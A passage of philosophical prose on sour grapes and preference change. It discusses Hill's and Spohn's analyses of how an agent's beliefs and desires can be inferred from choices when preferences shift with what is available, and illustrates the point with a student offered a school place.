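The extra offers work only if they leave the fox's beliefs and tastes unchanged. But in sour grapes, beliefs or tastes change with what is available, so lowering the vine may change what we want to measure. If the fox eats, he may have wanted the grapes all along, or he may have started wanting them again once he could reach them. In *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, Hill (2007) compares three models of the phenomenon with a view to the wider problem of how to relate an agent's decisions in different situations. To infer the fox's beliefs and desires from several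 choices, we have to assume something about what stays the same between them, and his choices alone can't justify that assumption.

A formal model can leave out other differences that matter. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* discusses agents who foresee that their preferences may change. In one example the change comes from new beliefs, and in another the agent's desires themselves change. For each model, Spohn gives two stories that fit it, and different strategies seem reasonable in each story. Knowing what an agent will prefer at each stage may therefore not be enough to decide whether it should welcome the change or guard against it.

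Daniel's friends face the same problem. If the school writes in August to offer him a place after all and he accepts within the hour, they may conclude that he never stopped wanting to be a doctor. But the letter has also given him a reason he didn't have in June to think well of the school.
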